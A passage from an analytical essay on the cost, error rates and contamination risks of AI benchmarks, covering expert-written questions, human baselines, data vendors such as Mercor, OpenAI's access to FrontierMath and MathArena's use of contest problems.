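Review can remove many of the wrong keys. In the example with 1,000 drafts, reviewers need to check only the 145 questions that remain after filtering, which include every wrong key. If they catch 80% of the wrong keys and reject no sound questions, 10 faulty questions remain out of 105, or just under 10%. With the stronger models that solve 98% of the sound drafts, the same reviewers leave 10 faulty questions out of 29, or 34%, the same share as in the 145 questions before review. Review therefore has to improve as models do to keep the error rate from rising.

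*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a small study that tested models on statistics exams, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and checked it against the original exam materials. The check found two wrong answer keys in a high-school exam with 25 such questions. Most of the other flagged questions were either difficult or impossible to answer without a picture or another question. It is much safer to treat a shared failure as a reason to recheck a question than as proof that the question is difficult.

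Human selection may also help explain a difference in label errors between two image tests in Guo's study. ImageNet-A began with photos that a classifier got wrong, and people then picked out the clear ones that showed a single object. About 10% of a sample had wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet itself. ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet 32% of the photos it took from ImageNet still have no correct label. However, ImageNet-Hard also used a much stricter filter, so human selection doesn't explain the whole difference.

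Checks that rely on agreement can also discard the questions a hard test needs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how its developers cleaned questions for training a model. They dropped questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, since those are more likely to have a wrong answer key, and in one check they accepted a question only if several independent solvers reached the same answer. This is sensible for training, where questions are plentiful. In a test meant to be hard, it removes the questions that the solvers can't answer, much as GPQA Diamond's selection rule removed those that human experts couldn't.

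Checking answers can't make the filtering models comparable with the rest, because the builder has removed the questions they could solve. The builder has to leave those models out of the comparison or test them on unfiltered questions as well. Reviewers can't turn an obscure fact into a test of reasoning either, though they can reject it, as they did with the hyperfactorials. There are also some questions that reviewers can't settle. Zhai and colleagues labelled each of their 689 unsettled questions with the kind of specialist needed to resolve it, but someone would still have to find and pay those specialists.

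## What an expert-written question costs

The author's fee is only part of what a test question costs. The builder also pays for reviewers to check the question, for other people to attempt it if the test is to have a human baseline, and for rejected drafts. Better models mainly increase the number of rejected drafts, while longer tasks mainly make the baseline more expensive.

### Counting only the questions that still work

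Suppose a builder pays $300 for each draft question and $100 for its review, and keeps one draft in four. A test of 100 questions then needs 400 drafts, which cost $160,000. If the baseline adds $200 for each question kept, the total is $180,000, or $1,800 per question. If models improve until only one draft in 20 is hard enough, the same test needs 2,000 drafts and costs $820,000, or $8,200 per question, although the writers still get $300 a draft.

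Some of those 100 questions will soon be too easy to be useful. A fairer measure of cost allows for that:

Cost per useful item = total spending ÷ number of items that still separate models after a stated time

A question separates two models when only one of them gets it right. If 30 of the 100 questions still separate the leading models a year after release, the $180,000 test has cost $6,000 per useful question.

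The result depends on the date and on which models are compared. When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out, at most three of its problems could separate any two models, because no model had solved the others. The number rose as models improved, but by the end of September 2026 it had fallen to one for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

GPQA cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics at the time. That is about $223 for each of its 448 questions. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which compares the cost of models with the cost of human experts, puts the pay for writing and checking GPQA questions at about $100 an hour. At that rate, $223 pays for about two and a quarter hours of work. That time had to cover the writing, the experts' checks and the outsiders' attempts of more than half an hour each, so the $100,000 total may be a little low.

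The same $100,000 spread over the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond is $505 each. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of independent test results, lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. They miss about 7 and 9 questions, so between 2 and 16 questions separate them, depending on how many mistakes they share. The cost per question that separates this pair is therefore between about $6,000 and $50,000. But Diamond was useful for roughly two years before it was saturated, so it cost about $4,200 per month of use.

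### What the published prices include

The prize money for Humanity's Last Exam was $500,000, which Phan and colleagues describe as $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 for each of the 2,500 published questions, but at least 1,950 of them won nothing. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

The $200 also leaves out a lot of unpaid work. The 70,000 logged attempts come to 28 per published question. If attempts averaged half an hour and the question writers had earned GPQA's $100 an hour, the writing alone would have cost $1,400 per published question. Half an hour is a guess, and some attempts were only rewordings of earlier ones. The 13,000 drafts sent to human reviewers got one to three reviews each, or 5 to 16 per published question.

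Epoch AI paid people directly to write problems for FrontierMath. Its recruiting posts offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, so the fees for the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 would have totaled $90,000 to $300,000. The posts also offered full-time contributors a base rate of $2,000 a month. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*, a job advertisement for someone to lead the work, lists a salary of $200,000 a year for an estimated seven months, or about $117,000. The per-problem fees and this salary together come to roughly $690 to $1,390 per problem, before any payment to reviewers.

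These rates don't apply to Tier 4, where each author spent weeks on a problem. Three 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour would cost $12,000. The original budget also leaves out repairs. Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 problems in June 2026, and spending a day of expert time on each would cost about $118,000 in total, as much as the project lead's salary.

The human baseline for FrontierMath was cheap by comparison. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* announced a contest that guaranteed each participant $150 for four and a half hours, plus $10,000 in prizes. With forty participants, it would cost $16,000 in total. But Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, so the contest measured what people can do in four and a half hours. Paying two experts to spend a full day on each of the 300 problems would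 cost $480,000 at $100 an hour, which is more than the fees and the lead's salary combined.

### Why baselines are taking over the budget

Long tasks make this problem much worse. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for potentially dangerous abilities, has skilled people attempt its software tasks so that it can rate the tasks by how long they take. In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, estimated the cost of two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. That is at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, and the researcher thought it could easily cost more than $1 million, or $20,000 a task, excluding task development.

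METR's earlier baselines were far cheaper. In a comment under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of the METR paper said they cost over $150,000 in total. That is about $1,000 for each of the 148 tasks with a baseline, though many of those tasks were short.

A million dollars for 3,200 hours is about $310 an hour, three times what GPQA paid. Failed attempts may account for some of the difference. In METR's original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. At that success rate, 100 usable baselines would take about 195 attempts. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the total would be about 6,200 hours, or $160 an hour.

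In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher who was GPQA's lead author, says that longer tasks need people with more specialised skills, who charge more and fail more often. But he says that creating the tasks was still more expensive and difficult than getting people to attempt them.

Judging by METR's own prices, both statements could be true, because the hourly rate for baselines determines whether they cost more than the writing. METR used to pay outside authors $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task. *Bounty*, its call for submissions, gives the example of a ten-hour task earning $3,000, or $4,500 with a bonus. If a task needs two baselines and neither fails, baselines at $100 an hour add $200 per hour of task length, which is less than the $300 for writing. At $310 an hour, they add about $620, roughly twice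 as much as the writing. At that higher rate, writing and baselining a 32-hour task would cost nearly $30,000.

Leaving out the baseline saves money, but then the builder has to estimate how long a task takes. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* describes a task that its author wrote and that nobody completed in a baseline attempt. METR's estimate had to rely mainly on the hours reported by a tester the author had recruited, and both of them earned more if the number was higher. The author says they reported honestly but still distrusts the estimate, partly because METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one. When the author reran METR's analysis without any estimated tasks, the overall trend barely changed, though this gives less assurance about the length of any particular task.

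### Why the prices are hard to compare

GDPval is OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate that it cost at least $566,296, or $429 for each of 1,320 tasks. This leaves out the time spent writing the tasks. They assume five reviews per task, paid at the average wage in each occupation, and 109 minutes per review, a figure taken from a different stage of the project. They rate their confidence in the estimate as low to medium. Their own model-written questions cost less than 50 cents each, but they concede that GDPval's tasks are better.

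| Test | What the money covers | Spending | Items | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Reported total | About $100,000 | 448 | $223 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Prizes only | $500,000 | 2,500 | $200 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Authors' fees and project lead | $207,000–$417,000 | 300 | $690–$1,390 |
| GDPval | Estimated review time | At least $566,296 | 1,320 | $429 |
| METR's proposed 32-hour tasks | Two baselines each | Over $1 million | 50 | Over $20,000 |

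The table's rows cover different expenses and different kinds of work, so they don't show that the price of a question has risen a hundredfold since GPQA. The METR row is a forecast for baselines only, while the row for Humanity's Last Exam includes no baseline. Pay is also a poor measure of effort when some authors work for prestige, and experts' rates depend partly on what AI companies offer them for training data. Most importantly, a 32-hour software task can show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes over several days of work, which no number of four-option GPQA questions would reveal.

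Each long task still counts as only one item, though. If a model's true success rate is 50%, a test of 50 tasks measures it to within about 14 percentage points either way, while GPQA's 448 questions measure it to within 5. Matching that precision with 32-hour tasks would require 448 tasks and about $9 million in baselines. A test builder with $1 million has to accept either shorter tasks or a much less precise score.

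### The cost in months

A test can also go out of date while people are still building it. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI meant MirrorCode to be very hard for AI. In this test, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Models could already do many of the early tasks before the test came out. Similarly, METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the larger set of tasks METR introduced in January 2026 as nearly saturated.

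In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. Rein's best guess, held with low confidence, was that this length doubles every four months. At that rate, it would reach roughly 40 hours after seven months, the time planned for FrontierMath. If a set of 32-hour tasks took that long to build, the best models would pass more than half of them on the day it was released.

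A test that models pass half the time is very good for comparing them, so the work wouldn't be wasted. But the builder would have missed the period when the test could show that models couldn't yet do such work. 32-hour tasks might even have been too easy before anyone began writing them, since the upper end of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 60 hours.

### Whether tests can still rule out danger

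The METR researcher who priced the baselines thinks more money will not be enough. They expect that if AI progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no score on a test from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

AI companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it fails tests of dangerous abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to show that earlier models were below its next danger level. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Outsiders may reasonably give less weight to a company's survey of its own staff than to a test the model fails.

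Burnham and Adamczewski are more optimistic in their podcast for Epoch AI. Adamczewski agrees that harder tests cost more, but argues that knowing what AI can do also becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful. If every other test were saturated, the one team with a test that still worked would be in great demand. Burnham suggests comparing the cost of tests with the revenue of AI companies, next to which a million dollars is small. This is a good answer to the complaint about money, provided that whoever benefits from a test is willing to pay for it, but it does much less to address the months of work.

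For those, Adamczewski points to AI. When pressed for a number, he guesses that AI doubles the speed of his work on tests, but warns that people are bad at estimating this. If the whole project in the example above went twice as fast, it would take three and a half months. By then, models would manage tasks of about 22 hours half the time, still well short of 32 hours. He also thinks three engineers would have finished MirrorCode much sooner than one, and several people can write tasks at the same time.

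The speed-up is less likely to extend to deciding what to test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Burnham had guessed that a model might be able to build a whole test on request six months to three years from then, probably closer to three years.

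Burnham also suggests starting with a small trial set at the hard end of the planned range, and dropping the idea if models can already solve it. This limits the potential loss, especially if the builder leaves the human baselines until last. By METR's figures, trying ten tasks on models first would risk only the cost of writing them, about $96,000, instead of more than a million dollars for baselines. A trial can show that a test is already too easy, but not how good models will be by the time the full test is ready.

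Burnham argues that even a test that is saturated on release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. The formula for cost per useful item can't capture this value, since it would divide the spending by zero useful items. It also doesn't count a task that every model fails, because such a task doesn't distinguish between models. But a company needs such tasks to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

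The two sides are therefore partly talking about different uses of a test. A saturated test shows something that models can do, whereas the METR researcher wants evidence of what they cannot do. Burnham could be right that tests will stay informative, and the researcher could still be right that the existing ones will stop being reassuring. The researcher also points out that an accurate test will not rule out a dangerous ability if the model really has it, which no test-builder can change.

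The forecast covers only tests that exist by the end of 2026, so new tests could still work after mid-2027. METR is trying to build them. Its November 2026 update added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

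### The test from a staff outing

Some hard questions are still cheap to make. Epoch AI made its furniture test, which top models mostly failed in May 2026, with only one piece of IKEA furniture and some time at a team offsite. Burnham allows a week for making a picture-based test, which would cost about $3,850 at the salary Epoch AI offered its FrontierMath lead. That is less than a fifth of the cost of the baselines for one 32-hour task.

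The test is cheap because it doesn't need an expert to write it. The writer only has to outperform the model at visual perception, and most people apparently still could in May. Costs have risen most for tests where the writer has to outperform the model on knowledge.

Adding more furniture and a proper human baseline would not cost much. If two people each spent half an hour on each of 50 manuals, the work would take 50 hours and cost $1,500 at $30 an hour, plus the price of the furniture or good photographs of it.

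Nobody can know in advance how long such a test will last. But even if the furniture test lasted only four months, a week's work would cost less than $1,000 per month of use, compared with about $4,200 for GPQA.

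## Companies that sell expert work for both training and testing

A test-builder can recruit experts directly, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath, or buy the work from a company that already works with experts. Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake sell such work, mostly to AI developers. It includes expert-written questions, rubrics (lists of points that a good answer must contain) and simulated offices containing documents and software. Developers use much of this material to train models, but it can also be used to test them. Scale AI, for example, sells training data and helped create Humanity's Last Exam.

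### From recruitment to delivery

A management consultant looking for extra income might write a test question for Mercor, the firm with the most detailed public record. Contrary Research describes an automated video interview of about 20 minutes and counted 468,000 applicants by February 2025. For its first test of professional work, Mercor wanted people with experience such as three years at a top consulting firm, and interviewed them for 30 to 45 minutes. It also preferred people who had labelled data before, according to *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025). Data labelling is mostly training work, so this preference favours people who already write for models.

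The consultant then drafts a request, gathers the documents needed to answer it, and writes a rubric. One sample case in the same paper has eight source documents and 22 criteria. Other experts review the case, and software runs further checks.

In Mercor's newer test, APEX-Agents, each task belongs to a "world", a simulated company with its own files, email and chat. Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents* reports 33 worlds, averaging more than 160 files each. Mercor sells training tasks in the same format. It delivers each world as a single file, which the customer's computers unpack into a working simulation. Each task adds instructions, settings and a grading program.

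A customer can test a model by running it on the task and recording the score, or use the same package to train the model by running it on the task many times and adjusting it towards the attempts that scored well.

Surge AI's training environments work similarly. A task may need a web browser, a spreadsheet, a file system and a calendar, and Surge AI says most tasks take at least 25 to 40 tool calls. The grader gives partial credit, such as for meeting 8 of 10 criteria, so a model can learn from an attempt that mostly failed.

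### What the market pays

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from developers of AI models. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays these figures from the news site The Information, which took them from a financial document. Revenue also grew quickly within those six months. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, reports that Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody said revenue in June was running at more than $2 billion a year. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation.

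About two-thirds of the revenue goes to the experts. Their share for the first half of 2026 is roughly $410 million, enough to pay for GPQA about 4,000 times.

Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more than five million experts in the network are "getting paid" to train models. Most of them must do little or no paid work, because $410 million divided among five million people is about $80 each for six months, less than an hour's pay at the rates Mercor's recruits can earn. The five million figure is therefore a better measure of how many people have signed up than of how many write questions.

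In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The average expert may well earn less than these advertised rates.

### Competing for the same people

An independent test-builder has to match these offers or give experts another reason to take part. GPQA paid experts about $100 an hour in 2023. Work that costs $100,000 at that rate would cost about $170,000 at the physicists' rate. At the physicists' rate, three weeks' work on a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem would cost $20,400, and the top fee of $1,000 for an easier FrontierMath problem would pay for less than six hours of work.

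It is less clear that the market leaves independent builders with fewer people to hire, because high pay also attracts people who had never considered such work. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, and that data annotator is fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American jobs. There are plenty of lawyers, so buying a few thousand more hours of their time probably makes little difference to the supply. Far fewer people know modular representation theory, so the same demand could make them harder to hire.

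Demand for expert work may also keep growing. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and sell to Chinese AI developers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. But independent test builders can offer experts public credit, which confidential training contracts usually lack. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, gave its contributors co-authorship.

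### What the vendors can do better

The vendors have a good case that they can build tests nobody else would. A university group can find physicists on campus but would struggle to recruit dozens of investment bankers. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that vice presidents and managing directors with more than ten years at leading firms helped write APEX-Agents.

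There is also a lot of work that no test covers. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with the 923 occupations in a standard American list. Only 208 occupations have at least one task with five or more test questions, including 12 of the 89 occupations for healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells tests, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, and a different choice of benchmarks would change the numbers, but the gaps are very likely real.

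Training on items is also a good way to find broken ones. In Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), engineers first checked that a model could memorize 32 tasks. It had unusual trouble with tasks graded on changes to files, and the cause was the grading software. They also found a presentation tool that returned nothing even when it had worked. Fixing such problems and making the surrounding software more helpful raised one model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7% without any training. The work also produced corrections for APEX-Agents. Someone who runs each item only once per model could easily mistake such faults for difficulty.

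The vendors' general claims about quality are harder to assess. Mercor promises in *Off-the-shelf data*, its catalogue of ready-made training sets, that experts create and review every task, but the catalogue gives no error rates. The history of Humanity's Last Exam shows that expert review alone doesn't guarantee a low error rate.

Experts might also use AI to write the items they are paid for, but there is little public evidence on this. Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that some contributors to FrontierMath: Open Problems "certainly used AI" to write their verifiers. That openly acknowledged programming help is weak evidence of what people do when a vendor pays them by the hour for original questions. A question drafted by a model would probably be a poor purchase, since the customer could have generated it for a few cents.

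### Training on near-copies

The more serious worry is that these firms sell training tasks very similar to the items in public tests. A model could then score well by practising on near-copies, even if no test item leaked.

Mercor's catalogue includes near-copies of several public tests. It has 12,000 tasks that extend SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 10,000 that extend Terminal-Bench. Another 3,558 are named for BrowseComp, a test of web research, and other sets are named for Humanity's Last Exam and GDPval. The catalogue also has 1,950 tasks for APEX-Agents in finance, consulting and law, about four times the 480 in the public test. Mercor says the world's top AI laboratories use these datasets.

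Mercor also provides good evidence that training on such tasks raises scores. In January 2026, Foody and colleagues reported that training on 874 of them had nearly doubled an open model's score on APEX-Agents. The score started at only 3.8%, so the gain was fewer than 20 of the test's 480 tasks. By September, Mercor had trained a larger model on 1,928 tasks, which the company describes as having "the same shape" as the public ones but sharing none of their worlds or prompts. That model's score rose from 16.1% to 27.3%, or by about 54 tasks.

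The experiments therefore confirm part of the claim, since a developer can buy a higher score without seeing any test items. Whether that score is misleading depends on what the model learned. In one example from the January experiment, a model had to check whether a company's payments to shareholders complied with American tax law. Before training, it accepted the documents without question and wrongly reported that the company was in substantial compliance. After training, it read the relevant sections of the tax code, recalculated the payments and found that one shareholder had received too much.

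That improvement would be useful to a law firm if the model had learned to check documents. But it may have learned that documents in such tasks usually hide a discrepancy, and the test can't distinguish the two. To find out, one could give the model the records of a company whose payments were all in order and see whether it still reported a violation.

Other results suggest that at least some of the learning is general. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) compared a model before and after training on nearly 2,000 tasks. Before training, the model wrote and ran code in 19% of its attempts and often got stuck repeating a broken command. After training, it used code in 98% of attempts and needed 43 steps on average instead of 72. These changes should help with many kinds of office work. Mercor (2026) later reported that the same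 model also improved on GDPval and on Toolathlon, a test of using software tools.

In the September experiment, most of the gain remained when the engineers replaced the harness, the software that gives the model its tools. The trained models also improved on Terminal-Bench, but not measurably on GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam. Surge AI got a similar result with training tasks that included no software engineering. Vaughan (2026) reports that the gains carried over to outside tests, none of which had influenced the training.

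All these experiments come from companies that sell the data, so they have an interest in finding large, general gains. The experiments also used open models that started out weak. Gemini 4 Argon now has the best score on APEX-Agents, 82.4%, on a leaderboard where Mercor also advertises training data. Nobody outside Google can tell how much of that score, if any, comes from training on similar tasks.

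### What would show that a score is inflated

The most direct evidence would come from a second test of the same kind of work, written by people with no connection to the vendor. Suppose model A has trained on near-copies of the vendor's test questions and model B has not. A scores 70% on the vendor's test and B scores 60%, but both score 55% on the new one. A's lead probably came from familiarity with the vendor's format. If A were also ten points ahead on the new test, the training would have taught it something more useful. The comparison with B is necessary because A's score could also drop if the new test were simply harder.

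Holding back some items from the vendor's own set can't replace this second test, because those items come from the same templates. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that the right kind of held-out sample depends on how broad a claim the test is meant to support. Unseen tasks in a familiar format are enough to show that a model can do more tasks in that format, but a test of whether it can do a banker's job needs unfamiliar formats as well.

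Mercor keeps its training worlds separate from its test worlds, and it kept the items of its first APEX test private. But the 480 tasks of APEX-Agents are public, so developers could also train on them directly. Having separate teams write the training and test tasks would be a further safeguard, but only if the teams also used different templates. Foody instead presents sharing as an advantage, saying that AI laboratories and other businesses draw on "the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure".

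An easier remedy would be for developers to list the training sets they have bought that imitate a public test, so that readers could discount the scores on that test.

Security matters too because one supplier may hold training data and unpublished test items for several customers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after an attack in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子.

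### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath raises a simpler worry, since OpenAI paid for the test and could see most of the answers. According to Epoch AI's own account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and Epoch AI then approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

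The contract also barred Epoch AI from publicly revealing the funding without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with at most 2% for earlier models. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released that day, acknowledged OpenAI's support but didn't explain what OpenAI owned or could see. Epoch AI explained OpenAI's ownership and access in January 2025, after complaints.

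Many of the mathematicians did not know that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI concedes that the contract would have allowed it to tell them this. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Some might have refused to take part or asked for more money if they had known.

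OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Even if it kept the promise, it could use them to compare experimental versions of its models, which no competitor could do. There was also no held-out set to check the o3 score against, because Epoch AI was still finalising it in January. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI had kept one, but bruce, summarising the dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that it did not exist yet.

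OpenAI had also run the o3 test itself. Epoch AI later got lower scores than OpenAI had reported, and suggested in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power. The problem sets also differed, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's.

The table shows what OpenAI could see once the held-out sets existed and how its GPT-5.4 Pro model performed in 2026, according to Epoch AI's figures. It excludes the public sample problems.

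| | Problems | OpenAI has the problem | OpenAI has the solution | Score where OpenAI has the solution | Score on the held-out rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

In Tiers 1–3, the model scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as one would expect from cheating. But the difference is not statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, it would have to be about 15 points to be significant, so the comparison could miss a moderate advantage. The held-out set is also a weak check because OpenAI lacks only the solutions. It has the problems and could hire mathematicians to solve them.

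Epoch AI withheld the other 20 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, and the difference on those problems was in the opposite direction. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them in the held-out set. It is also reassuring that Claude Fable 5 led on the corrected benchmark even though Anthropic had no access to the private problems.

The errors in the original benchmark allow a more sensitive check. A model that had memorised the wrong stored answers would reproduce them, which a model working out its own answers would rarely do. Epoch AI could count how often each company's models gave those wrong answers in the old runs. If OpenAI's models gave them much more often than other companies' models, and only on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

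The evidence so far gives no good reason to think that access inflated the later scores, but it can't rule out that access inflated the first o3 result. Testing new models will add little evidence, because near-perfect scores leave almost no room for a difference between scores on the held-out problems and scores on the rest.

### Selling the verifiers

Epoch AI has kept sole ownership of its newer test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which has support from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. It sells access to the test's verifiers. Epoch AI says that anyone may buy access and that the proceeds help to expand the test, whose main cost is paying mathematicians. Only OpenAI has bought access so far.

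A buyer of a verifier can check as many attempts at an unsolved problem as it likes without asking Epoch AI. It could have a model try a problem 10,000 times and pick out the one attempt that worked, or use the verifier to grade the model during training. The verifier can't leak a solution, because nobody has one, and a solution found this way is still a real mathematical result. But if OpenAI's models solve more of the problems than a competitor's, part of the reason may be that OpenAI could check more attempts.

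Through the sale, Epoch AI also earns money from a company whose models it evaluates. This time it has disclosed the arrangement on the test's page, and the company's competitors can buy the same access. They could also write their own verifiers, though Epoch AI describes that as laborious.

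## Annual competitions as a source of questions

Test-builders who can't afford to commission questions can take them from competitions. Mathematics and programming contest committees write new problems every year anyway. MATH, a 2021 test, consisted of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Skuse recalls that an average computer science doctoral student scored about 40% on it and the best models about 5%. By 2024, OpenAI's o1 had reached 94.8%.

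Old competition problems and their solutions have usually been online for years, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by testing models on each new competition's problems as soon as the contest ends. A model released before the exam can't have trained on it.

### What a committee provides for free

Competition organisers check their problems for originality, at no cost to the test-builder. The MathArena group spent about $2,000 on model fees, not counting development costs, to run more than 50 models on 162 problems from 2025. That is less than 1% of the prize money for Humanity's Last Exam.

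Competitions also provide a human baseline, because thousands of people take the same test. In 2025, the baseline score for the top 1% of participants was 84.4% on the AIME and 66.8% on HMMT, a harder tournament that Harvard and MIT students organise.

Human scores from different years can help reveal contamination. If the 2024 AIME was easier than the 2025 one, people and models should both have done better on it, so a larger improvement among models suggests contamination. Balunovic and colleagues found that many models scored higher on the 2024 AIME than the human results would predict, often by 10 to 20 points, and by about 40 for QwQ-32B-Preview. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, probably because fewer training sets include it.

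### About a hundred problems a year

Annual competitions supply few questions. The table covers the best-known contests, including the USAMO (the American olympiad for school students), the Putnam (for North American undergraduates) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Its two programming contests are the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, and the ICPC World Finals, for university teams.

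| Competition | New problems a year | What contestants hand in |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | A whole number |
| HMMT (February) | About 30 | A short answer |
| USAMO | 6 | A proof |
| IMO | 6 | A proof |
| Putnam | 12 | A proof |
| IOI | 6 | A program |
| ICPC World Finals | 12 in 2025 | A program |

That is about 100 problems, less than a third the size of FrontierMath. Smaller university tournaments add some more, and websites such as Codeforces hold programming contests year-round, though most of their problems are easier than those in a World Final.

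With so few problems, luck affects scores a lot. If a model would solve 90% of AIME-style problems in the long run, its score on one year's 30 problems has a standard error (roughly the typical gap between the score and that 90%) of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 30), or about 5.5 percentage points. It could easily score 83% one year and 97% the next. A model with a true rate of 95% would solve only 1.5 more problems a year on average. If the two models' mistakes were independent, a gap of that size would take about 210 problems, or seven years of the AIME, to become statistically significant.

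MathArena gives each model four attempts at every problem and averages the results. Balunovic and colleagues treat the 120 answers to 30 problems as independent, which halves the standard error to 2.7 points. This is reasonable for estimating how well a model does on those 30 problems, but the error is too small for estimating how well it does on competition mathematics in general, because a model that doesn't know how to solve a problem will tend to fail it all four times.

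Pooling several contests helps more. Across four competitions with 130 problems, GPT-5 scored 91%, plus or minus 2.4 points, and ranked between first and fourth. The rankings from AIME, HMMT and a Carnegie Mellon tournament also agreed closely. The proof contests are too small for even pooling to help. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the MathArena group's follow-up paper, recommends using them only to track the progress of the whole field, not to compare models.

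### How MathArena marks a paper

The MathArena researchers copy out the problems, check them for typing errors and run the models within a few hours or days of the contest. For short answers, a program converts the model's answer into a standard algebraic form and compares it with the official one. A language model also grades the answer, and a person checks any case where the two results differ. With only 30 problems, one formatting error can lower a model's score by more than three percentage points.

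Proofs need human graders. Contests don't usually publish their marking schemes, so the graders write their own and decide how much credit to give for partial progress. Two graders then mark each proof without knowing which model wrote it.

In 2025 the group warned that models might saturate the short-answer contests as early as 2026, and they did. *Beyond Benchmarks*, from May 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the AIME and HMMT. It also scored 98% on the USAMO. On the previous year's USAMO, the best model available before the contest had scored just under 5%. Of the evaluations in the original study, the group actively maintains only the one based on Project Euler, a website that keeps adding math problems to be solved by programming. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 55% of a batch of problems then recently added to the site.

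The group also tried selecting the hardest competition problems. In August 2025 it collected 12 problems that every model it tested had failed, all from that year's contests, and called the set Apex. Apex was filtered against models, but faulty answer keys are less of a worry than in Humanity's Last Exam because the problems come from major contests with official answers. By May 2026 the best model scored 80% on Apex. The selection delayed high scores by about nine months, but it left a test with only 12 problems.

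### New problems that were already online

Testing a model soon after a competition prevents it from training on the exam first, but somebody may have asked the same questions before. Balunovic and colleagues used an AI search agent to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. It found similar ones for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and for one HMMT problem.

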